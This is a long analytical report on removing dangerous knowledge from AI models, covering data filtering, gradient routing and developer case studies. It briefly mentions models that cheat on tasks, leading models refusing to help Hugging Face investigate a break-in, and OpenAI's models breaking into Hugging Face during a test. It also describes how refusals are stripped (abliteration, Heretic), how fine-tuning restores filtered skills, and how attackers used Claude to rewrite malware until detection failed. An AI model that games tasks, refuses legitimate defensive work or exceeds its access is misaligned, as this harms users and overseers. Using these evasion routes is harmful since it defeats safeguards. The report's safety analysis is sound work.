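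A filter could slow this kind of training, because a model learns nothing from attempts that all fail, and one that lacks the relevant knowledge will fail more often. But the model may need only an occasional success. If it solves a task once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, and training can then make the approach that worked more likely.

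Reinforcement learning is a greater threat to filtering in computer security than in biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a test program worked, and can repeat this thousands of times, while checking a laboratory procedure takes materials, equipment and often days of work. OpenAI assumed that an attacker using reinforcement learning on gpt-oss would have a budget in the millions of dollars. Few individuals could pay that, but developers already use reinforcement learning to make their models better at programming, so a developer who filtered out text about hacking could restore some of the skill by accident.

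### O'Brien's second thoughts

By autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, thought the paper had been too optimistic. It had focused on what filtering could do and should have tried harder to show how an attacker would defeat it. O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on relevant data or put the information in the prompt. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time, but not as models become more capable. A robust safeguard would have to stop a model from learning the dangerous material later and from reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt. O'Brien thinks this will require new science, not just wider use of known methods.

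The 2025 experiments had already shown both weaknesses, but O'Brien's estimate of how much they matter has since changed. O'Brien now attributes the paper's argument that a model adds little to a search tool to a time when people mostly used AI as a chatbot. O'Brien knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. This undermines the assumption that a model is useful only to people who lack the information it provides. However, it is one person's experience with software, and it doesn't show that agents would help as much with laboratory work.

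Some replies were more hopeful. One researcher who had been pessimistic about filtering had become more optimistic. Another doubted O'Brien's concern that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution, because he or she had seen them publish little about it. At a hearing with the AI Security Institute in October 2026, Sarah Edwards, a member of the UK Parliament, asked why a model for specific public-sector tasks needs to learn from everything in the world. A narrower model would have less general science from which to reconstruct dangerous knowledge. But it would also be less useful for other work, so this approach is poorly suited to the general-purpose models that most people download.

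## Can dangerous knowledge be confined to a part that is cut out?

When a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. Gradient routing is meant to reduce the effect of such mistakes. The developer leaves the dangerous text in the training data, steers what the model learns from it into a chosen set of weights, and deletes those weights before release.

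### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, any passage can change any weight. An algorithm calculates the gradient, which gives how much to raise or lower each weight to make the passage more probable. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of these changes depending on what the text is about.

The developer first labels the text that belongs to the forget domain and adds extra neurons (small computing units with their own weights) to some layers of an untrained model. The developer then trains the model with a mask, a set of multipliers for the gradient. For ordinary text, every multiplier is 1, so training is unchanged. For labelled text, the multipliers are still 1 for the extra neurons but zero or negative for the original neurons in those layers, so the extra neurons do most of the learning. The whole model still helps predict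 every passage. After training, the developer deletes the extra neurons and briefly trains the rest of the model on ordinary text to repair the damage from the deletion.

A toy model with two weights shows how one training run can yield two models. Suppose a passage on virology has two possible next words, and the model gives the right one this probability:

*p* = *e*ˢ ÷ (1 + *e*ˢ), where *s* = *c* + *m*

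Here *c* is a permanent weight and *m* a removable one. Both start at zero, so *p* is 50%. Whenever a weight learns from a passage, training raises it by 1 − *p*, the remaining error. The developer labelled ten passages that contain the fact, so only *m* learns from them. It rises by 0.5, then 0.38, then 0.29, and reaches 2.26 after the tenth passage, when *p* is about 91%. The developer overlooked an eleventh passage, so both weights learn from it. By then the remaining error is 0.09, so *c* rises to only 0.09.

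The full model, which the developer keeps for vetted users, now gives the right word a probability of 92%. For the public release, the developer sets *m* to zero, and the probability falls to 52%. If the developer had instead filtered out the ten labelled passages, the eleventh would have raised *c* to 0.5 and the probability to 62%.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the removable weights predict a subject well, unlabelled related text leaves little error for the permanent weights to learn from. The order of the text matters, though, because *c* would have risen to 0.5 with either method if the overlooked passage had come first.

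Their first test on removing knowledge used a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and the aim was to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 of them. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed. When they labelled all the forest and tree stories, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing was no more robust than RMU, the easily reversed unlearning method, once they corrected for the general damage.

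The team also tested a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the model's average loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on hazardous biology text, so the deletion initially did more harm to the domain it was meant to spare. The team then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and attacked it by retraining on two biology documents. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology, but only 0.03 higher on web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the neurons had absorbed related knowledge too. However, retraining on two documents is a very weak attack, and the results depend heavily on which text and neurons the developer chooses.

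### Tolerating missed labels

*Beyond Data Filtering*, a study led by Igor Shilov, improved on this design. The original mask interrupts the gradient, or learning signal, as it travels back through the network, which also distorts the updates to weights that should learn. Shilov and colleagues calculate the whole gradient first, then set parts of it to zero in every layer. They also switch off the removable weights whenever the model trains on text labelled as safe, so that it learns to work without them.

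| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | All | Removable only |
| Labelled as safe | Permanent only | Permanent only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

To measure the effect of missed labels, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, the removable part of each layer was 64 of its 2,048 neurons and one of its 32 attention heads, the units that relate tokens to one another. The team hid the labels of some Spanish stories and calculated:

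leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training text

When about 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, were unlabelled, the reduced model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

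These results support the claim that routing tolerates missed text better than filtering, but the test was easy because Spanish looks very different from English and the missed stories were a random sample. A real classifier tends to miss passages that don't resemble the ones it catches, and those may also be the hardest to absorb.

A more realistic test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain and labels from Wikipedia's own automatic topic classifier. The models had 254 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues compared routing with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a wide one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each loss of performance as a share of the training computation:

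penalty = 1 − (computation an ordinary model needs to do equally well ÷ computation in its full training run)

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Wide filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient routing | 99% | 38% | 5% |

After routing and deletion, the model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computation. With the narrow filter, the figure was 5%. The filtered models improved in general knowledge because the computation saved was used to train them on more text about other subjects.

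Routing removed the most biology knowledge, but the narrow filter came close and did far less harm to knowledge of related subjects. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare the methods at points in training where the models perform equally well on other subjects, and by that standard routing removed more biology knowledge than either filter. Which comparison matters more depends on how dangerous the last few percent of that knowledge is.

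Routing made the lost biology about as hard to relearn as filtering did. Relearning it took about 92 million tokens of biology text after either routing or the wide filter, 85 million after the narrow filter, and 13 million after RMU. Routing's advantage is that it handles bad labels better, but someone with suitable text can still undo it.

### Several subjects and larger models

Roland and colleagues, at the company AE Studio and Anthropic, extended the method to several subjects at once. Each layer of their model has a large core and a small module of extra neurons for each subject:

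layer output = core(*x*) + *a*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *a*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the layer's input, and each *a* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training on virology text always updates the virology module. In the main experiments, half of this text also updates the core. Preventing all of it from updating the core would isolate the knowledge better but make the full model worse. On a set of children's stories, letting all the labelled text update the core, instead of none, raised performance on kept subjects from 0.88 to 1.04, but also raised it on removed subjects from 0.69 to 0.89.

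These scores are compute ratios, so a score of 0.7 means the model does as well as an ordinary model 70% of the way through training. The next table compares the methods on the same stories, using models with about 26 million parameters. MaxEnt is an unlearning method, and the add-ons are small sets of weights that the team trained on top of a filtered model.

| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after retraining |
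|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Routed modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model with add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

One routed model could therefore replace several filtered ones. The results were similar for an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. However, a ratio of 0.77 is far from ignorance, and filtering did no better.

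Routing again differed most from filtering when labels were missing. The team removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as ordinary, and its ratio for removed subjects was 0.85. With routing, the ratio was 0.60, but general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). This is better evidence than the Spanish experiment because the subjects were realistic, but the team again chose the missing labels at random. Roland and colleagues list errors that follow a pattern as an open question.

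The team's comparison of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters also included routed models. With only the virology module switched on, these did about as badly on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp as filtered models did. So with routing, as with filtering, larger models lost more ability relative to ordinary models of the same size, though they were still better at the removed subjects than smaller models were.

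Larger models also recovered less when the team retrained them on the removed subjects, but this is partly because the attack used about half a million tokens per subject regardless of model size. That is 1.3% of the text on the subject in the 800-million-parameter model's training data, but only about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as much text in their attack on filtered models. Nobody has yet tested routing against an attack of that size on a model with billions of parameters.

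A related method divides knowledge much more finely. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) argue that gradient routing is impractical for millions of text sources because each needs a separate set of neurons. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Every article activates the same 500 neurons per layer, plus its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Switching off an article's selection removed most facts found only in that article but preserved those that also appeared elsewhere. The method is therefore better suited to removing a single article at a publisher's request than to removing a dangerous technique described in many papers, unless the developer groups those papers as one source.

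### A full model and a reduced one

The main practical advantage is that a developer can offer both a safer model and a more knowledgeable one. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology, while other users get a model without it. Training two large models separately would roughly double the cost, whereas a single run with four removable modules gives 16 versions of the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes how a hosted service could match sensitive answers to users' verified credentials, but leaves open how to verify them.

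This method is worth using only if the full model performs well. In the Wikipedia experiment it didn't, because the settings that removed biology best also kept the model from learning it well. Its penalty on biology was 85% even before deletion. Shilov and colleagues cut this to 30% with looser masking, but the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99% to 88%, so the reduced model kept more biology than either filtered model. Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model did better, with a compute ratio of about 0.98 for virology when its module was switched on.

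However, a developer that needs only two versions may not need routing. It could release a filtered model and teach a private copy the dangerous subject through a small add-on. In the 800-million-parameter tests, this worked about as well as routing. But the add-ons interfered with one another when the team switched on several at once, and with half the labels missing they did no better than filtering. The tests may also overstate how well add-ons work, since a small add-on might not be able to hold a much larger body of knowledge.

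It is uncertain whether any of this would work in a leading model. The 5-billion-parameter model learned from about 100 billion tokens, while OpenAI used trillions for gpt-oss. The tests measured how well models predict text, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training to follow instructions would preserve the separation. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used routing on a 32-billion-parameter model after pretraining, but to remove a habit of cheating on tasks rather than knowledge. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate. Like filtering, deletion leaves the model able to use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

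Keeping a full version also creates a risk of theft. None of these studies estimates that risk, but the design suggests that a leak would be serious. In the 800-million-parameter model, switching the virology module back on restored the knowledge without any retraining. Each module has 49 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. If one leaked, anyone with the matching public model could add it back, and the developer could not recall either file. A developer who filters the data and never trains a full version avoids this risk, but has no virology model to offer the biosecurity laboratory.

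## How far have developers changed what they do?

Researchers showed in 2023 that anyone with a model's weights could cheaply remove its refusals. A few developers of open-weight models have taken dangerous material out of their training data, mainly in biology, but developers rarely check how easily someone could restore the missing skill. The clearest case of capability removal in a leading general-purpose model dates only from October 2026, and the removal had little measured effect.

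### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes had tested in July. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come after pretraining. As this training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to a group of security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the mid-training data, the selected text that a model learns from between pretraining and fine-tuning.

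Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general programming tasks. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It also argued that open models help defenders, for instance by letting more organisations check old software that is rarely reviewed for security.

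To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Both had to attack recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. They were given the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to get the ability to run any code they chose. The table also includes scores for two other open-weight models on the same test, taken from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

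| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal took away about a sixth of what the model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor:

share of gain removed = (90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

Even this could easily be chance if the test was small. The smallest number of tasks that would produce all four scores is 21, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. If Moonshot used 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal.

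The comparison between the released model and Kimi K3 is more telling, because the score still rose from 33.3% to 81.0% without the security data. The filter may have missed some security material, but general training in programming and long tasks probably accounts for much of the rise. That fits Irregular's view that open-weight models trail at hacking mainly because they are less reliable over long operations, and no developer wants to make its models less reliable.

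Moonshot also started filtering only after Kimi K3 had finished pretraining, so whatever the model had already learned about security was still in the weights. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works far less well when it starts partway through training. K3.1 Pro is therefore a poor test of what thorough pretraining data filtering could do in cybersecurity.

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so outsiders could test the model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest network.

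AISI measured what the released model can do, not how easily someone could restore what Moonshot took out. The computation would probably not be much of an obstacle. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its design uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered biology models with about 305 million tokens of text. By the main term of the formula that Maiwald and colleagues used, training K3.1 Pro on the same amount would take:

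6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 305 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

At the speed and price those researchers assumed, that is about 157 hours on one H100 processor, or $630. In practice the attacker would have to rent dozens of processors at once, because at one byte per parameter the weights alone would fill the memory of 35. Reinforcement learning on hacking tasks would cost more, since the model has to generate every attempt. But an attacker may not bother, because the removal seems to have reduced the model's skill only slightly.

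Kyle O'Brien thought one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", or making a weak safety measure look strong, because the headlines left out how small the effect was. That seems a little harsh, since Moonshot published the unflattering comparison itself. Few developers have released figures for the same model with and without a safeguard, and outsiders couldn't have calculated the effect from the finished model.

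### GLM-5.3

Two months earlier, Zhipu AI had done nearly the opposite with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Zhipu presented this as a way to help defenders find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

The model also became much better at turning flaws into working attacks, which Zhipu had not intended to the same degree. *GLM-5.3*, the description published with the model, says that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes this to Zhipu rewarding the model for succeeding at security tasks, which improved whatever skills earned the reward, including exploitation.

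Zhipu responded by delaying the release of the weights rather than retraining the model without those tasks. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks of extra safety evaluation, giving selected security partners access in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

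The same article lists the protections Zhipu added: systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights, and it is easy to remove.

Zhipu published the weights on 28 August under a licence that allows fine-tuning and commercial use. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. That requirement might influence a large cloud company, but it doesn't constrain a criminal with a private copy. Zhipu acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

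A delay can still help if defenders use the time well. Zhipu said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But maintainers have to write a fix for each flaw, and users have to install it, which often takes much longer than two weeks.

Zhipu also had some evidence that defenders need a capable open model. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, after leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards. Removing cybersecurity skills from every model would have blocked this legitimate work too. This is a serious objection to capability removal in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques.

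### What other developers leave out

Developers of biological models have gone further, partly because their users lose less when data is removed. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale published ESM3-open, a protein model trained without viral proteins or proteins from organisms and toxins on the US government's list of dangerous agents. The Arc Institute and its partners followed in 2025 with Evo 2, a DNA model, and left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Both developers cited the risk of misuse. Someone studying human genes or designing an industrial enzyme can do without most of this data, although a vaccine researcher may miss it.

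The Evo 2 team checked the exclusion and found that the model performed poorly on human viruses. In 2025 James Black and other outside researchers tested whether the ability could be restored by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also identify coronavirus mutations that help the virus evade immunity, though only slightly better than chance. Maiwald and colleagues' later experiment with protein models, in which recovery cost under $100, suggests that a more thorough attempt could recover more of Evo 2's ability.

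Developers of general-purpose language models also routinely filter their training data, but usually for other purposes. Meta's paper on Llama 3 describes removing websites likely to contain unsafe material, adult content or large amounts of personal information. Google's documentation for Gemma describes filters for child sexual abuse material and for personal and other sensitive data. These filters aren't designed to keep knowledge of virology or hacking out of a model. A developer that hasn't attempted capability removal can therefore still truthfully say that it filters its training data for safety.

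OpenAI filtered weapons-related text from the training data for gpt-oss to limit the model's dangerous knowledge, but the model still did well on the WMDP biology quiz. Readers learn little from hearing that a developer filtered its data unless the developer also reports what it removed and how much dangerous knowledge remains in the model.

O'Brien judged in autumn 2026 that open-weight developers were only beginning to invest in filtering and had neglected research into safeguards that would last. The public record largely supports this view of language-model developers, but the view is less fair to developers of biological models, who began filtering two years earlier.

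### Deciding by comparison

Developers often justify an open release by comparing the model with others, so they may never have to ask whether they could remove its dangerous skills. The American company Thinking Machines did this for its Inkling models. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that, because the models were not among the most capable, the main issue was whether their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company recommends widening access in stages as evidence comes in, and accepts that a model may be too risky to publish now but acceptable later. It also warns that matching existing models does not by itself make a release safe. OpenAI had based its decision to publish gpt-oss partly on a similar comparison by Wallace and colleagues.

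Moonshot chose a looser standard. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's results are consistent with this, since Mythos 5 came out about four months before K3.1 Pro. But an open model that only matches an older closed one can still give attackers a new advantage, because they can use it without being monitored or risking a ban.

By the stricter standard, the removal may have mattered more than its size suggests. On Moonshot's test, the version with the security data would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, while the released version scored below it. If those small differences are real, Moonshot avoided setting a new high for open-weight models in writing exploits. On AISI's test, however, K3.1 Pro reached a level that no earlier open-weight model had. A developer that relies on comparisons can therefore reach different conclusions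 depending on the test it chooses.

### Closed developers keep the capability

Companies that host their models have mostly kept dangerous skills in them and controlled who can use them. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. They could not have used it this way if Anthropic had removed its ability to find vulnerabilities.

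After internal tests couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capability in its Astra model, OpenAI slowed the model's development until suitable safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it limited access to the model's strongest cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) lists other safeguards, including more reliable refusals and monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. OpenAI has also set up a trusted access programme for people who work in defence, and was still deciding which capabilities to restrict.

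Hosted services rely heavily on classifiers to block harmful biology requests or answers. Anthropic introduced stronger classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its researchers published their filtering experiment three months later, so the company was also exploring capability removal as an addition to these controls.

Controlled access also has drawbacks. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic was in effect deciding by itself who could use one of the most advanced cyber tools ever built, while some security experts and open-source developers wanted every defender to have it. Developers can also switch their own controls off. OpenAI had done this for testing when its models broke into Hugging Face, and it believes its usual safeguards would have prevented the incident.

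A closed developer can sell a dangerous skill to vetted customers and withdraw access later, so removing the skill means giving up something valuable. An open-weight developer has to give every user the same skills, so it has a stronger safety reason to remove dangerous ones. But it also competes on coding ability, and K3.1 Pro shows how closely coding and hacking are linked.

### What the rules ask for

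Legal pressure to remove capabilities is weak. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report on new frontier models, but it doesn't require them to remove any particular knowledge. In August 2026, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios' report on GLM-5.3.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public within the country. A week before Moonshot's announcement, the government proposed export controls that are more relevant to open-weight models. Baptista reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether publishing the weights of a general-purpose model would count as exporting such a tool. If it did, GLM-5.3's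 ability to find vulnerabilities could become a legal problem for Zhipu, and other Chinese developers would have a strong reason to remove that ability from their models. Moonshot's removal was probably not a response to the draft, because the company had to make its training choices before the proposal appeared, and it gave a different reason.

The European Union comes closest to asking for safeguards that last. Its AI Act exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but not those that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists filtering the training data as one possible measure. It also calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such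 as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Refusal training alone would be unlikely to meet that standard in an open-weight model, but the code lets developers choose what to use instead.

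## How much harm have models without safeguards caused?

Whether developers should do more depends partly on what people have already done with models that lack safeguards. People make sexual images of others without their consent on a large scale, often with open-weight models. Criminals and spies also use AI for fraud and hacking, but most well-documented cases involve closed models, whose developers can see what their users do. In biology, the public record includes blocked requests and worrying claims but no confirmed attack.

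### How many uncensored models are there?

Abliteration deletes a model's refusal pattern. The US public broadcaster NPR, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. A free program called Heretic can abliterate a model in as little as a few minutes after the user types two lines of instructions.

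Stokel-Walker's count of more than 6,500 for July 2026 also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic". But Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, had already put the number at about 7,000 in November 2025, so the totals evidently depend on the search criteria. The tenfold rise NPR reports is a better guide to growth, although uploaders may also have become more likely to use the tag.

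Download figures are scarcer. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, has said that people used the program to make more than 3,500 models, which had 13 million downloads, an average of about 3,700 each. The number of users can't be worked out from downloads, because one person may try dozens of models and automated systems download files too. Downloads also don't show what anyone did with the models. Weidmann says that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and security researchers and police have legitimate reasons to want one.

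Some uploaders openly offer models for hacking. Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in early October it took down a copy of GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had released only days earlier. The makers of a third GLM-5.3 variant claim that it produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a victim types. These are the uploaders' advertisements, so they show that someone wants to supply hacking models, but not that the models work as described or that criminals use them.

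### Sexual imagery and child abuse material

The best-documented harm comes from image generators rather than the chat models that most refusal research studies. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched the listings of thousands of image models on Hugging Face and Civitai, another sharing platform, for variants adapted to depict a particular real person. The team's announcement, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), reports nearly 35,000 such variants, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. Of these variants, 96% depicted women. Nobody knows how many images they produced, since a single downloaded model can generate any number.

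Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, tried to measure what people ask such tools to do. Their organisation, the non-profit AI Forensics, set up its own image-editing pages on Hugging Face and recorded the requests for a week. Every user got an error message instead of an image.

After removing duplicates, the team had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, the target was a minor. Few of the people were recognisable public figures and most looked like ordinary people, though the team couldn't tell how many of the pictures were AI-generated.

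Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum for the share of sexual requests, because they didn't advertise their pages as sexual. But the figure could also be too high, because people who got an error may have reworded their request and tried again, and removing duplicates wouldn't catch that. The team also used an AI model to classify the requests and checked only some of the results by hand. Even if the true share were half as large, sexual requests would still be a major use of these tools.

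Other tools on the site would probably have done what these users wanted. The team asked nine models behind leading image-editing pages to make the person in an AI-generated picture topless, and seven complied with the plain request. A separate review of the code behind popular pages for making images and video found that only 3% of the pages showed signs of checking the result for explicit content, and none checked the request.

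The image models produced these results without anyone having to remove refusal training, and the people who built the pages hadn't added a filter. Hugging Face runs the pages on its own computers, so it could also block such requests. Its policy prohibits sexual content made without consent, but when a news site sent it links to pornographic deepfake models of celebrities, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. One that stayed up was a video model that referred to an actress at age 15.

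Casper describes open models as the "tool of choice" for offenders who make child abuse material, because the models run on the offender's own device, where nobody moderates the output. This claim doesn't indicate how many images offenders make, but it does identify a use for which downloadable models have a clear advantage over hosted ones.

But hosted models have caused similar harm. In late December 2025, Elon Musk shared an image of an undressed woman made with Grok, the hosted model from his company xAI. By outside estimates, users asked Grok for 4.4 million images in the following week, up from about 311,000 the week before. Not all of those requests were sexual, but a separate analysis found that undressing people without their consent was Grok's main use. A hosted model with weak safeguards can therefore cause this kind of harm quickly, though its developer can stop it by changing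 the service.

### Fraud and hacking

The most detailed evidence on AI-assisted crime comes from Anthropic, a developer of closed models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The fraud cases include a network of fake dating apps.

In one espionage operation that Anthropic links to the Russian state, the attackers used Claude to build fake login pages, break into accounts and sort stolen data. They also had AI agents check whether security products recognised their malware and, if any did, rewrite it until none did. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

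Several criminals with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, also used Claude. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One of them broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

These are confirmed harms, but the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are closed models with safeguards. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. A broader Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two thirds of them had used AI to write malicious software, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

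Evidence about open-weight models is much thinner. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, January 2026) reports that researchers found thousands of servers running such models outside the controls of the big AI platforms. In hundreds of cases, someone had removed the guardrails. The researchers warned that criminals could use the servers for spam and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money). But the missing guardrails don't show that anyone has used the servers for crime.

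NPR reports that the AI security company Alice found a more direct link on a cybercrime forum, where one user wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls and another recommended Heretic. The exchange shows that would-be fraudsters know about uncensored models, but it isn't known whether the first user later cheated anyone.

Researchers have shown that an open-weight model can do serious damage. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a malicious website. If someone visited it in Firefox, an attacker could take files from the visitor's computer without the visitor doing anything else. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the site. Neither this experiment nor the best-known break-in by models without their usual safeguards was a crime by an outsider. In that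 break-in, OpenAI's closed models got into Hugging Face during a test.

### The flaws and break-ins of October 2026

In October 2026, several severe software flaws became public within days of one another. AI had clearly helped find some of them, but its role in the attacks that followed is harder to determine.

The most serious case involved PHP, a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites. Under certain conditions, two flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. In one, a request that reached its memory limit at a specific moment could cause PHP to leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, as the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains.

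*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, discovered these flaws and built working attacks using closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A human-led audit had already noticed one of the flaws in 2024, so in that case the models helped turn a known weakness into a usable attack. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) recounts that PHP's security team couldn't agree on how to fix that flaw and knew of no way to use it in an attack.

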